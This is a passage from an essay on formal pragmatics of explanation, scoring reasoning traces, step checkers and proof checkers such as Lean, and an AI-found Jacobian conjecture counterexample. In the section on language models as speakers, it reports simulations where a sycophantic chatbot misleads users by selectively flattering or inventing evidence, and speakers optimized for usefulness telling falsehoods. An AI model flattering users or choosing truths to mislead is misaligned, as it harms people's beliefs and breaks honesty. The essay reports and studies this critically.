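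Suppose a house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know whether either is the sort of thing that causes fires. He considers four causal structures equally likely: only the thatch matters ($\mathcal{M}_R$), only the drought matters ($\mathcal{M}_D$), a fire needs both ($\mathcal{M}_\wedge$), or either is enough ($\mathcal{M}_\vee$). He lives nearby, his own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. His rewards are:

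| | $\mathcal{M}_R$ | $\mathcal{M}_D$ | $\mathcal{M}_\wedge$ | $\mathcal{M}_\vee$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Now suppose the true structure is $\mathcal{M}_\wedge$, so Alice can truthfully cite either cause. "Because of the thatch" rules out $\mathcal{M}_D$, and "because of the drought" rules out $\mathcal{M}_R$. Either way, the probability of the true structure rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the two answers are equally informative about it.

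They are not equally useful, because they change Bob's estimate of what keeping his roof would bring him. Before he hears anything, that estimate is $(-1+1-1-1)/4 = -1/2$. After "thatch" it is −1, and after "drought" it is −1/3. The account turns estimates into behaviour with the formula

$$\pi_{L0}(a \mid m) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_L \sum_{(\mathcal{M},u) \in \mathcal{K}} P_{L0}(\mathcal{M}, u \mid m)\, R(a, \mathcal{M}, u)\Big),$$

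where $\pi_{L0}(a \mid m)$ is the probability that he takes action $a$ after message $m$. The number $\beta_L$ measures how reliably he picks the better option. At 0 he chooses at random, and as it grows he comes closer to always choosing the best. With $\beta_L = 1$, the chance that he replaces his roof is $1/(1+e^{-1/2})$, or about 0.62, before he hears anything. It rises to 0.73 after "thatch" and falls to 0.58 after "drought".

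Another neighbour is deciding whether to move to an area without droughts. He would rather stay, but not if droughts cause fires. Moving brings him 0 in every structure, while staying brings 1 in $\mathcal{M}_R$ and −1 in the other three. With the same $\beta_L$ and the same true structure, the two men fare like this:

| Answer | Chance of replacing the roof | Change in reward | Chance of moving | Change in reward |
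|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | | 0.62 | |
| "Because of the thatch" | 0.73 | +0.11 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| "Because of the drought" | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.73 | +0.11 |

Each man does best when he hears the cause that bears on his own decision. Hearing the other cause, which is equally true, leaves him slightly worse off than hearing nothing.

The contrast depends on Bob sometimes picking the worse option. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard mostly let $\beta_L$ be infinite, which would make Bob always pick the better one. He would then choose to replace his roof before hearing anything, since −1/2 is less than 0, and neither answer would change his mind.

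### The speaker's choice and what a listener can infer from it

Alice can work out what her words will do. If the true situation is $(\mathcal{M}, u)$, the reward she can expect Bob to get after message $m$ is

$$U_S(m, \mathcal{M}, u) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \pi_{L0}(a \mid m)\, R(a, \mathcal{M}, u).$$

She subtracts a cost for the effort of saying and understanding the message, and tends to choose the message with the best balance:

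$$P_S(m \mid \mathcal{M}, u) \propto \exp\big(\beta_S\,[U_S(m, \mathcal{M}, u) - \mathrm{Cost}(m)]\big).$$

Here $\beta_S$ measures how reliably she picks the best message. The pragmatic listener, $L$, knows that she chooses in this way. He weighs each situation by how likely she would have been to use those words in it:

$$P_L(\mathcal{M}, u \mid m) \propto \mathrm{Prior}(\mathcal{M}, u) \cdot P_S(m \mid \mathcal{M}, u).$$

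He then acts on these beliefs, with probabilities $\pi_L(a \mid m)$. The goodness of the explanation is his expected reward minus what he would have got by acting on his prior beliefs:

$$\mathrm{Goodness}(m, \mathcal{M}, u) = \sum_{a} \pi_L(a \mid m)\, R(a, \mathcal{M}, u) - \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{Prior}}(a)\, R(a, \mathcal{M}, u).$$

A negative result means that Alice should have kept quiet.

The account needs a listener who thinks about the speaker, as another of its examples shows. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders if that is another. The right apology is worth 1 to him. The wrong one, which either leaves out the birthday when it matters or reminds Charlie of it when it doesn't, is worth −1. Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name only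 one cause. "Because you were late" is true in either case, so a literal Bob learns nothing and can expect a reward of 0, as before. A pragmatic Bob reasons that Alice would have named the birthday if it had mattered. He apologises only for being late and gets a reward of 1, so the explanation has a goodness of 1 even though he already knew the cause she gave.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) found in experiments reported in *Inference from explanation* that people do draw such inferences. Participants who knew the causal structure could infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal or unusual, and those who knew how normal the cause was could infer the structure.

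The same reasoning makes a true but badly chosen explanation more harmful. Suppose the Bob with the thatched roof assumes that Alice always picks the best message for him. She would then cite the drought only if thatch were harmless, so when he hears "because of the drought" he concludes that thatch is harmless. His chance of replacing the roof falls to 0.27. If a fire in fact needs both thatch and drought, the goodness of her answer is about −0.35, compared with −0.04 for a Bob who takes her answer literally.

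### Why the account needs truth as well as usefulness

Whether the thatch was a cause of the fire depends on the causal structure and is the same for both neighbours. The formula for goodness covers only the value of hearing about the thatch, which depends on a neighbour's prior beliefs, options and rewards.

A false answer can have a high score. Suppose only the thatch matters, but Alice tells Bob, who takes her literally, that the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Her answer improves his decision about the roof by 0.11, exactly as much as the true answer would. If he later has to decide whether to move, the same false belief makes that decision worse by 0.11. The formula for the speaker's choice allows such an answer because it includes the answer's usefulness and the effort of giving it, but not whether it is true.

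Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated speakers who use this measure of usefulness. A listener had to pick one of three objects whose value depended on their shape and colour, and a speaker who knew the values could send one message, such as "circles are worth 2". Speakers who aimed only to inform always told the truth, and their listeners earned 0.54 on average. Speakers who aimed at the listener's reward told the truth 36% of the time, and their listeners earned 1.28. But when those listeners applied their new beliefs to other sets of objects, they earned 0.52, slightly less than the listeners who had heard only truths. Speakers who had to consider all nine objects at once told the truth 53% of the time, or all of the time if they always chose the best message. A speaker who aims to be useful may therefore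 become honest if she considers enough of her listener's later choices, but it is safer to require truth separately.

When an explanation is about a language model's own answer, the truth of the "because" sentence corresponds to faithfulness, and its goodness is one measure of audience fit. The formula doesn't include logical validity. Alice's answer about the thatch doesn't entail that the house would burn, and Bob doesn't need it to. The formula also leaves out Bob's satisfaction, because goodness is measured by outcomes and he might be quite pleased with an answer that led him to keep his roof.

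### Relevance, brevity and the right level of detail

Earlier theories often list the virtues of a good explanation, such as brevity, but leave open how to weigh them against each other. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard try to derive these virtues from usefulness. The example of the two neighbours shows how relevance follows from usefulness, and the common preference for causes the listener has not heard of usually follows from it too. If Bob already knows that drought causes fires, "because of the drought", read literally, changes nothing, while "because of the thatch" still improves his decision about the roof by 0.15.

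A longer explanation is better only if its extra value to the listener exceeds the increase in the cost term. Bob finds his milk gone, and both his roommates, Charlie and Dana, have been drinking it. Confronting both of them is worth 1 to him, and confronting only one is worth 0. If Alice says "Charlie took some", a Bob who takes her literally can't decide between confronting Charlie and confronting both, so his expected value is 1/2. If she names both, he gets 1. The longer answer is therefore better unless the extra words add more than 1/2 to Alice's cost. In the thatched-roof example, adding the drought to "because of the thatch" would bring Bob nothing, so the short answer is better if the extra words have any cost.

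The formula for goodness does not include cost, although cost affects which message Alice picks. A tedious explanation and a crisp one could therefore get the same score if they had the same effect on Bob's decisions. Anyone using the formula to evaluate real explanations would probably want to subtract the reader's effort.

The right level of detail depends on what the listener could wrongly infer. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Bob wants to buy targets for a demonstration and doesn't know whether the bird also pecks at crimson, blue, both or neither. He scores 1 for buying exactly the right colours and 0 otherwise, so his expected score from guessing is 1/4. If Alice says the pigeon pecked "because it's red", Bob infers that crimson works and blue doesn't, since otherwise she would have said "coloured". He buys the right targets, so the explanation's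 goodness is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. "Because it's scarlet" is also true, but Bob infers from it that only scarlet works and buys the wrong targets, so its goodness is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4.

Most people who ask why something happened have no practical decision to make, such as whether to replace a roof. For them, the account substitutes a game in which the listener picks one variable and scores by how often changing it would change the outcome. Suppose there is a drought 80% of the time and 10% of houses have thatch. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 80% of the time and ending the drought only 10%, so Alice should cite the thatch. If either is enough, the figures are 20% and 90%, and she should cite the drought. In experiments, people also prefer to cite the unusual cause when both are necessary and the usual one when either is enough. The game assumes that curiosity about causes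 is fundamentally an interest in control, which is less convincing when someone asks why a distant star exploded, since nobody could change that.

These virtues fail for some listeners, as we would expect if they are only by-products of usefulness. Suppose the shop sells the targets only in scarlet or in a full set of colours, and Bob gets 1 for buying the full set if the pigeon pecks at every colour and 1 for buying scarlet if it doesn't. Without an explanation, he thinks the pigeon probably doesn't peck at every colour and correctly buys scarlet. If he hears "because it's red" and takes it literally, he thinks "every colour" is as likely as not and buys the wrong targets half the time, so an answer with the usual level of detail is worse for him than no answer. Unusual knowledge can have a similar effect. "The short circuit caused the fire" is normally clearer than "the most noteworthy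 event of the year caused the fire", but not to a listener who knows which event that was and has never learned the term "short circuit".

### An earlier definition without a speaker

The holiday tan example comes from an older literature. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives a definition of explanation that also depends on what the listener knows. $X = x$ must meet four conditions to explain a fact. The fact must hold in every situation the listener considers possible. $X = x$ must be a cause of the fact in every one of those situations where $X = x$ is true. No smaller part of $X = x$ may be enough. The listener must consider $X = x$ possible but not already know that it is true.

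In their version, Victoria has been to the Canary Islands. Her holiday fails the second condition because she might have gone in bad weather and got her tan at a salon. Only "she went to the Canaries and it was sunny" is a full explanation. The holiday alone is a partial explanation, and its goodness is the probability that it was a cause, given that it took place. With five equally likely situations, this probability is 2/3, the same as the chance of sun given a bare remark about Rome. Halpern later revised the definition. The version in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) requires some part of the explanation to belong to a cause, which may include further events.

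In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard object that an explanation can get a perfect score on this measure and still be extremely improbable. They also note that the fourth condition excludes "it had a thatched roof" if Bob has already seen the roof. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of a causal model. Somebody who knows that a patient worked with asbestos can therefore still learn that asbestos causes cancer. The larger difference is that Halpern and Pearl's definition has no speaker and no decisions. It treats thatch and drought alike for both neighbours, so Alice can't use it to choose which one to mention.

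### When the speaker is a language model

In its examples, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* assumes that the speaker knows the true causal situation and wants only to help. It leaves relaxing these assumptions to future work. They are reasonable for Alice, who knows where she has been, but they may not hold when a language model explains its own answer.

Experiments on faithfulness have to determine whether models know what led to their answers, but the formula shows how ignorance would mislead a listener. If Alice wrongly believes that only the drought matters, she will sincerely tell the Bob with the thatched roof that the fire happened because of the drought. The drought is a real cause, but Bob relies on her knowledge when he interprets what she left out, which leads to the loss of 0.35. The auditor of the triangle problem could make the same mistake with a trace that doesn't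 mention the false hint. An informed and helpful speaker would have mentioned the hint if it had affected the answer, so a reader who assumes such a speaker will take its absence as evidence that it had no effect.

The assumption of cooperation looks no safer. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that sometimes flatters the user by choosing the statement that will most strengthen the opinion she has just expressed. The user updates her beliefs perfectly but at first assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Over 100 rounds of conversation, a chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence made half the users at least 99% confident in a falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped, but even a chatbot that flattered in only 10% of its replies misled users more often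 than an impartial one did.

A warning helps with this but doesn't solve it. A listener who knows that the speaker has other aims can include those aims in $P_S$ and discount what she hears. Warned users did better in simulations by Chandra and her colleagues, but a flatterer who told only truths could still mislead them. It did so more often than one who also made things up, perhaps because selection is harder to detect than invention. The simulations used a yes-or-no question, so they can't show how often real readers go wrong. They do show that checking each statement for truth is not enough if the speaker chooses which truths to mention.

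Tests of language models suggest that their aims are mixed and easy to shift. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) asked models to act as a guide who tells tourists what features make a mushroom valuable, and scored helpfulness with the formula for $U_S$. Prompting a model to reason step by step made it more helpful but often less honest, although GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a related formula for polite speech, such as a comment on a friend's bad cake. Reasoning versions of the models gave more weight to being informative and less to being kind. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the balance in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same goals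 did in people.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are better evidence that the balance can change than of where it is now. The researchers also gave the models the relevant facts (the values of the mushrooms or the speaker's real opinion of the cake). They therefore tested how a model uses knowledge it has, which is the easier part of explaining its own answer.

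A knowledgeable and helpful model may still have little to offer some readers. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ gains nothing from an explanation $Z$ that depends only on those two:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}},$$

where $R$ is the best expected reward that anyone could get from the information in the subscript. This doesn't contradict the roof example, because their ideal agent knows how the evidence relates to the state of the world and Bob doesn't know what causes fires. It does mean that such an explanation helps only readers who could not have worked out its content for themselves. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

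Applying the goodness formula also requires knowing the listener's beliefs and rewards, which developers seldom know. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) avoids this problem with a system that learns from listeners' preferences between explanations, so the listeners don't have to be described in advance. The system explains an image classifier's prediction to someone who can't see the image. In a study with human readers, tailoring explanations this way made the readers better at the classification task.

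## Tests of logical validity, and proofs that are correct before they are understood

Checking whether a conclusion follows requires no knowledge of Bob's beliefs or aims, unlike scoring an explanation for him. But in practice, people who evaluate reasoning traces check several things at once, and one of them depends on the reader.

### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed how researchers score reasoning traces and sorted the criteria into four groups. Factuality means that the problem or a reliable source supports the facts in a step. Validity means that the step contains no logical error. Coherence means that earlier steps supply whatever the step relies on, and utility means that the step helps to reach the correct answer.

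Here is a short derivation of the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 8 cm and 15 cm:

1. The legs are 8 cm and 15 cm long.
2. The square of the longest side is the sum of the squares of the legs.
3. $8^2 + 15^2 = 64 + 225 = 289$.
4. The longest side is $\sqrt{289} = 17$ cm.
5. The perimeter is $8 + 15 + 17 = 40$ cm.

It passes on all four criteria, but a small change can make it fail on any of them:

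| Criterion | Change to the derivation | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Step 1 gives the legs as 8 cm and 16 cm | The problem says 15 cm |
| Validity | Step 3 gives the sum as 299 | 64 + 225 is not 299 |
| Coherence | Step 5 comes straight after step 1 | Nothing shows where the 17 came from |
| Utility | An extra step gives the area as 60 cm² | The area is correct, but the perimeter doesn't need it |

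Factuality and validity together come close to soundness, and neither depends on the reader. But some researchers use "validity" more loosely than logicians do. Some count a step as valid only if earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. By the looser definition, "The triangle is blue" is a valid step in a derivation that never mentions color, even though it doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

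Utility doesn't depend on the reader either, though it can depend on which model continues the trace. A common way to measure it is to stop after step $k$, have a model finish the problem $N$ times and count how often it succeeds:

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } i \text{ reaches the correct answer}].$$

Suppose step 3 gives 299, but the model redoes the sum and reaches 40 cm in seven runs out of ten. The wrong step then scores 0.7. Another measure compares the probability that a model gives to the correct answer $g$ with and without the trace $t$:

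$$\log_2 p(g \mid t) - \log_2 p(g).$$

If the trace raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, it is worth 2 bits to that model. Like the goodness formula for Alice and Bob, this measures what a text changes for its recipient, but here the recipient is a model and only the final answer matters.

Researchers first used utility as a substitute for validity because measuring it requires only a known final answer, not an expert to label the steps. Lee and Hockenmaier report that evaluators do better when they use both. Utility and validity differ when a wrong step still leads to the right answer, as in the trace that gave a hypotenuse as 16 but then used 13 when adding up the sides.

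Coherence depends on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier call it "inherently subjective and pragmatic". In their example, one team of annotators marked the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in a set of science explanations, and another team marked it as unnecessary. Annotators often disagree about which steps a trace may leave out, which helps to explain why few automatic measures of coherence exist. A pupil would need step 2 of the derivation, but a teacher would not. So when researchers score reasoning, they are partly scoring how well it suits a reader they haven't specified.

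### Models that check steps

Many automatic checkers are language models. A process reward model, for example, is a language model adapted to output a number for each step instead of text, so it gives no reason for its score. Some of these models learn from steps that people have labelled right or wrong. Others learn from whether continuations from a step succeed. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that this training signal measures only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct.

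The alternative is to use an ordinary language model as the judge, which can give reasons but requires more computation. Some judges answer yes or no for each step, and others follow a rubric. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has the judge rate a trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. A 4 for factuality means "mostly accurate with minor factual errors". That is a reasonable grade for an essay, but one minor error can invalidate a proof.

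Researchers test checkers on solutions in which people have already found the errors. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes an older test, ProcessBench, in which the checker has to identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. Pandit and colleagues built a harder test in October 2025. They had three leading models of the time write proofs for 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems. Experts then spent more than 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and marked 58% of the steps as correct. Because one wrong step makes a solution flawed, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 flawless solutions out of 72, even though more than half its steps were correct.

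Pandit and colleagues ran 29 checkers on these solutions. Let $r$ be the share of correct steps that a checker accepts and $w$ the share of wrong steps that it catches. They report

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + w}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2rw}{r + w}.$$

A checker that accepted every step would have a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0. Some of the results for single steps were:

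| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy (%) | Balanced F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | judge | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | judge | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | judge | 54.3 | 18.4 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | process reward model | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 55.8 | 35.5 |

The two scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B accurately judged about 98% of one kind of step, correct or wrong, and about 10% of the other. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers mark nearly every step as correct, so it must have caught only about 10% of the wrong steps. The best checker, GPT-5, had rates of about 94% and 79%, so it still misjudged about a fifth of either the correct steps or the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy was only 70.6% when it had to find the first error.

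Success on easier problems did not carry over. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task here. Newer models will have raised the best scores since then, but a checker's scores on school mathematics are still a poor guide to how well it will check proofs that are hard for it.

The experts also marked a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, so the test does not measure the validity of each step on its own. If step 3 of the triangle derivation wrongly gives 299 and step 4 correctly takes the square root of 299, step 4 counts as an error even though it follows from step 3. Lee and Hockenmaier describe checkers that separate invalid steps from valid steps that rest on a mistake, by showing the judge only the earlier steps that a given step uses. Long reasoning traces pose a different problem, because they often include a mistake, a remark that something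 has gone wrong, and then a correction. A single score for the mistaken step doesn't record whether the model later corrected it.

Judges also overrate text that reads well. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues report that models checking their own reasoning may confidently call it coherent when one step does not imply the next. To address this, they alter steps and measure whether later ones depend on them. Evaluation can also be circular, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against training a model to satisfy one judge and then using a judge from the same family for the final evaluation.

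### Proof checkers

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using mechanical checks, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than judgments of plausibility where possible. It adds that validity is more direct evidence of a model's ability to reason than of the quality of its explanations.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. For Lean, a widely used one, somebody first has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A persuasive style makes no difference, since the program doesn't respond to style. What can go wrong is the translation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

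$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean will accept it as a statement, but no proof of it can pass. A slip that made the theorem easier would do more harm, because a proof could then pass and people might think Lean had checked the theorem they cared about.

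Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. A proof's size can also be an obstacle. Anthropic sent the same author a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which compiled only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The checker can also have faults, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026.

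A similar method works on explanations in ordinary language. Explanation-Refiner, a system that Xin Quan and colleagues presented in 2024, has a language model translate an explanation into logic and passes the result to Isabelle, another proof checker. If the proof fails, the model uses the point of failure to revise the explanation and tries again. Take the host who told his guest "The heating's on" when she asked why the water was hot. With $H$ for the heating and $W$ for the hot water, the prover cannot get from $H$ to $W$. The model adds "if the heating is on, the water is hot", and the proof goes through:

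$$H \nvdash W, \qquad H,\; H \rightarrow W \vdash W.$$

The repaired text is a valid argument, but the guest learns nothing more from it because she had already supplied the missing premise herself. The prover would also have accepted the false story about hot springs, since that was valid too. Such repairs are most useful when the reader would dispute the missing premise. Adding a premise that everybody knows makes the explanation longer without improving it.

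People can check a proof formally without grasping it as a whole. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his proofs, which he still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it.

### A counterexample that took minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn $n$ numbers into $n$ numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is invertible nearby, so different inputs close to that point give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the whole map is invertible.

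On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI system Claude Fable:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which anyone can confirm by differentiating and multiplying out. Yet three different points have the same image:

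$$F\big(0,0,-\tfrac14\big) = F\big(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\big) = F\big(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\big) = \big(-\tfrac14,0,0\big).$$

For the second point, $xy$ is −3/2, so the last coordinate of the image is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, and the other two are as easy to work out. The map sends three points to one, so it can't be inverted. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) completed an independent check in Isabelle, dated the same day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

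The check doesn't show why such a map exists. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote the next day that in this form the construction looked like "a massive miracle". For three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, the determinant could have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish. The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each polynomial.

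Others had already explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, rewrote that explanation to use as few miracles as possible. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic $t^3 - 6t^2 + 11t - 6$, for example, is the product of $t-1$, $t-2$ and $t-3$, so it splits in three ways:

$$(t-1)(t^2-5t+6) = (t-2)(t^2-4t+3) = (t-3)(t^2-3t+2).$$

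Three different pairs have the same product, so multiplication can't be undone globally, and three points above share an image. It can be undone locally as long as the linear and quadratic factors have no root in common. For example, if the cubic changes slightly, so that its roots are 1.01, 2 and 3, anyone who knows that the linear factor had the root 1 can tell that it now has the root 1.01.

What remains is to fit this into three dimensions. A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, which Tao calls $a$ to $e$. He imposes two conditions, one to keep the roots apart and fix the scale of the factors, and the other to hold one coefficient of the cubic constant:

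$$a^2e - abd + cb^2 = 1, \qquad ad + bc = 1.$$

The pairs that satisfy both form a three-dimensional set. This set must be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space by polynomial changes of variable, or the example would not be a map of the kind in the conjecture. If $a$ isn't zero, the equations determine $d$ and $e$ from the other three numbers. If $a$ is zero, they reduce to $cb^2 = 1$ and $bc = 1$, which happen to have only one solution, $b = c = 1$, although equations of these degrees could have had six. Because there is only one, the set has the required equivalence, and a change of variables recovers Alpöge's formula.

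The digestion explained where the formula comes from and why it has each of the two properties that had seemed to conflict. But Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why the set has the right shape, and he relies on calculation there. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen address the smaller question of which combinations of variables appear in the formula. They explain these by simple properties but leave the coefficients as an open problem.

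The explanation came about a day after the proof, and Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several of his calculations. The case therefore gives no reason to think that AI can't help explain its results. But the explanation still took further work, with a different aim, after the result was known to be true.

### Papers with code, and authors on video

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had produced. According to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code. Readers first had to find out what the code proved. The post counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not promised more, and readers had to rely on the prose for the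 rest of the argument. The known errors were also in prose, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

Exposition was a separate shortcoming. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI committed to improving the citations, exposition and presentation in later releases. A Lean file can't supply any of these. Other releases have treated the formal proof and the explanation as separate products from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each of ten results from August came with both a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), with Axiom's system, mathematicians write an academic explanation to go with the formal proof once the problem is solved.

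STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with each 2027 submission in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is needed because people can use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the context, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves.

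The rules separate explaining a result from proving it. The video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof, so a good talk can't make up for a bad argument. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits, even though the committee says it mainly evaluates the paper. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years, so a quick filter would clearly help reviewers. The committee calls the policies experiments, and they are better evidence of what it fears than of how many authors can't explain their papers. A video also tests whether the author understands the proof, but an author who does may still give a talk the audience can't follow.

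### Thurston and the aim of a proof

Many mathematicians who discuss these cases refer to Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, in which he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics and treated proofs as only part of the answer. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

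*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) reminds readers who quote the essay out of context that it was also a defence of Thurston's own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results based on intuition, and had named his geometrization theorem, about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. In their view, he had offered a grand insight without publishing the full proof. This is the reverse of the Jacobian case, because Thurston had the understanding and could pass it on in conversation, while the written proof had gaps. Together, the two cases show that either understanding or proof can come first, which is better evidence that they are separate achievements than either case would be alone.

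In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but they thought he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates their concern. Thurston had pointed out that experts quickly believed the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details contained a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed later in 1994. Experts can understand the idea of a proof and still miss a gap in it, so the details still need to be checked.

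Sanderson (2026), who makes videos about mathematics, argues in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* that mathematicians should give academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations. A proof may begin with an unexplained definition, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only when the reader can see what problem it solves. It may also start from a natural but wrong idea and then repair it, whereas every statement in a proof must be correct. Those deliberate errors would lower its scores for factuality and validity. Sanderson says that such texts will never have an equivalent of the proof checker Lean. As a rough check, he suggests asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from, which tests coherence and relies on the reader to notice gaps.

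### Proofs that explain by themselves

Some proofs need no separate explanation. In one dimension, the Jacobian conjecture is true because a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant is a sloping straight line, which takes each value exactly once. Anyone who follows this proof knows both that the result is true and why. Sanderson himself says that the scope of a proof is to explain why a theorem is true. Tao's digestion is also a complete proof, so one could describe the events of July 2026 as a better proof replacing a bad one, without treating explaining as a separate activity.

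This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks of explanation as a coat of paint on a finished argument. Sometimes the way to explain a theorem is to find another proof. But a check for validity can't pick out the proof that explains. Take the formula $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$. A proof by induction confirms it for $n = 1$ and then shows that, if it holds for $n$, it holds for the next number:

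$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}.$$

In another proof, we write the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $n+1$, so twice the sum is $n(n+1)$. Lean would accept either proof, but most people would say that only the second shows where the formula comes from. Likewise, Alpöge's bare formula and Tao's account prove the same theorem, and a proof checker gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

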